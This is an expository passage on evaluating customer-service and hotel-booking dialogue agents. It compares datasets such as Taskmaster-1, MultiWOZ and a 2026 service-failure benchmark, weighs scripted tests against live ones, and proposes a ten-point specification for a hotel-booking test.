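Taskmaster-1's users chose the details themselves, so they weren't copying from a list or limited to a small database. The one-writer dialogues contain the names of 8,218 different people, places and things, compared with 1,338 in MultiWOZ. In one of them, both films the user wants to see are sold out and the user gives up, an outcome that cannot happen in MultiWOZ's test set.

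The users in Byrne and colleagues' dialogues were still pretending to be customers, and the instructions told them to choose a city other than their own. Without a fixed database, a tester also can't check whether a booking was correct. The dialogues written by one person cost about a sixth as much as the spoken ones, but they contain no genuine misunderstandings because the writer always knows what both sides mean. In the spoken dialogues, some users rushed through with short phrases. Byrne and colleagues describe them as uncooperative, and they stopped inviting workers whose behaviour caused problems. They may have excluded some of the people who behaved most like real customers.

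Byrne and colleagues also treat high perplexity as a sign of variety. By that measure, their dialogues written by one person (16.3) are much more varied than their conversations between two people (6.4). But two people talking is surely closer to real use than one person writing both parts, so perplexity is a poor guide to realism.

Chen and colleagues gave customers prompts such as "You want to keep your subscription another year." The customers didn't know the company's policies or what the agent would need from them, so customer and agent had to work out the problem together. The chats were live, and customers sent several messages in a row and corrected their own typing. Training the agents was expensive, and only about one in five candidates passed the 20-question test, which required a score of at least 80%.

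However, the dataset covers only one industry, and its 55 kinds of problem occur about equally often rather than at their real frequencies. The designers told customers that the agent was human, which may have led them to write more fully than they would to a machine. The designers also removed conversations with too few actions, probably including some in which the customer would have given up. Neither dataset lets the system under test converse with a live user, so evaluating it on recorded turns from either one would still produce policy mismatch.

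### Benchmarks based on real use

Newer benchmarks take more of their material from real customers or companies. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used public exchanges between customers and companies on the social network X to build 2,500 complaint scenarios for airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services. The exchanges were often too short for a full test, so they kept the facts of each complaint and reconstructed the rest, including the events before it, what the customer expected and what the company's records would contain.

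The simulated customer explains the problem gradually and can leave. In the hotel scenarios, GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, lost 38% of customers, while GPT-5 lost 5%. Agents often offered compensation before finding out what had gone wrong, and did much better when they had the customer's full account from the start. A test in which customers volunteer everything would have missed this weakness.

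Ng and colleagues used real complaints but aimed for balanced coverage of 184 categories, so the scenarios don't reflect how common each kind of complaint is. They also chose the final scenarios by hand from about 12,500 that had passed a filter for plausibility and coherence, so the strangest complaints may be missing. In addition, people who complain in public are probably not typical customers.

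*AlphaEval* (2026) has 94 tasks based on what companies require of agents in actual use. CRM-Agent-Bench takes some of its workflows from applications that practitioners and experts helped develop, but its records are invented. Such tasks can be closer to a company's needs than MultiWOZ's, but they do not show how customers phrase their requests or how often they change their minds, which a hotel would also need to know.

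### The case for scripted tests

A benchmark should keep some scripted tests alongside live ones. A script costs little to run, gives every system the same input and can use invented customers, which avoids exposing anyone's private messages. Braggaar and colleagues point out that automatic measures are also quick and usually have precise definitions, so other researchers can identify what they leave out.

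Scripts are especially good at locating faults. If a live conversation ends with the wrong booking, the mistake could have happened at any turn. A developer could instead keep 300 recorded messages in which guests give or change a date, and rerun them after every update. If the new version resolves "the night after" to the same night, the developer can see exactly which message it got wrong. Joint goal accuracy is a good measure for this purpose.

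*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent in commercial use. Its developers can choose a fixed set of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions, depending on how much accuracy they need. They know the workload in advance and can compare results question by question. The paper recommends recalibrating the sets after major changes to the agent and running the full benchmark from time to time. Similarly, a hotel could run scripted tests every day and live tests before a major release.

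### A revised hotel-booking test

A test for the hotel group's assistant could follow the specification below. The numbers are suggestions, and the real frequencies would have to come from the group's records.

1. **Claim:** The score estimates the share of guests who get a suitable booking, or a correct explanation of why they can't have one, at the first attempt.
2. **Source:** The designers label at least 1,000 recent enquiries from chat, phone and email, including abandoned ones. They replace personal details with invented ones in the same format.
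3. **Tasks:** The test has 2,000 different tasks in five groups of 400: plain bookings, late changes of mind, misunderstandings, unsupported requests, and combinations of these.
4. **Users:** Simulated guests trained on the records hold live conversations with the system. They can object, change their plans or leave.
5. **Scoring:** A booking passes if it meets the guest's final wishes and leaves other records untouched. The system must also have told the guest nothing false about the booking or the hotel. Human judges check a sample of the automatic verdicts.
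6. **Repeats:** Each system attempts every task three times, and the analysis treats the three attempts as related.
7. **People:** Travellers with real plans hold 500 conversations with each of at least two systems, spread over the five groups. Clerks can correct any booking that goes wrong.
8. **Reporting:** The designers publish the weighted total, the raw score and the score for each group, all with standard errors. They report false confirmations separately.
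9. **Security:** Each release has new hotel names, and most tasks stay private. An outside auditor can inspect them.
10. **Scripts:** A public set of recorded turns tests dates, prices and corrections after every update, but does not count towards the total.

This comes to 6,000 simulated conversations per system. A hotel with less money should first drop the repeats, which would cut the cost by two-thirds and still leave 400 tasks in each group. Cutting each group to 50 tasks would save more, but the test would usually miss differences of less than about 28 points in how two systems handle a late change of mind.
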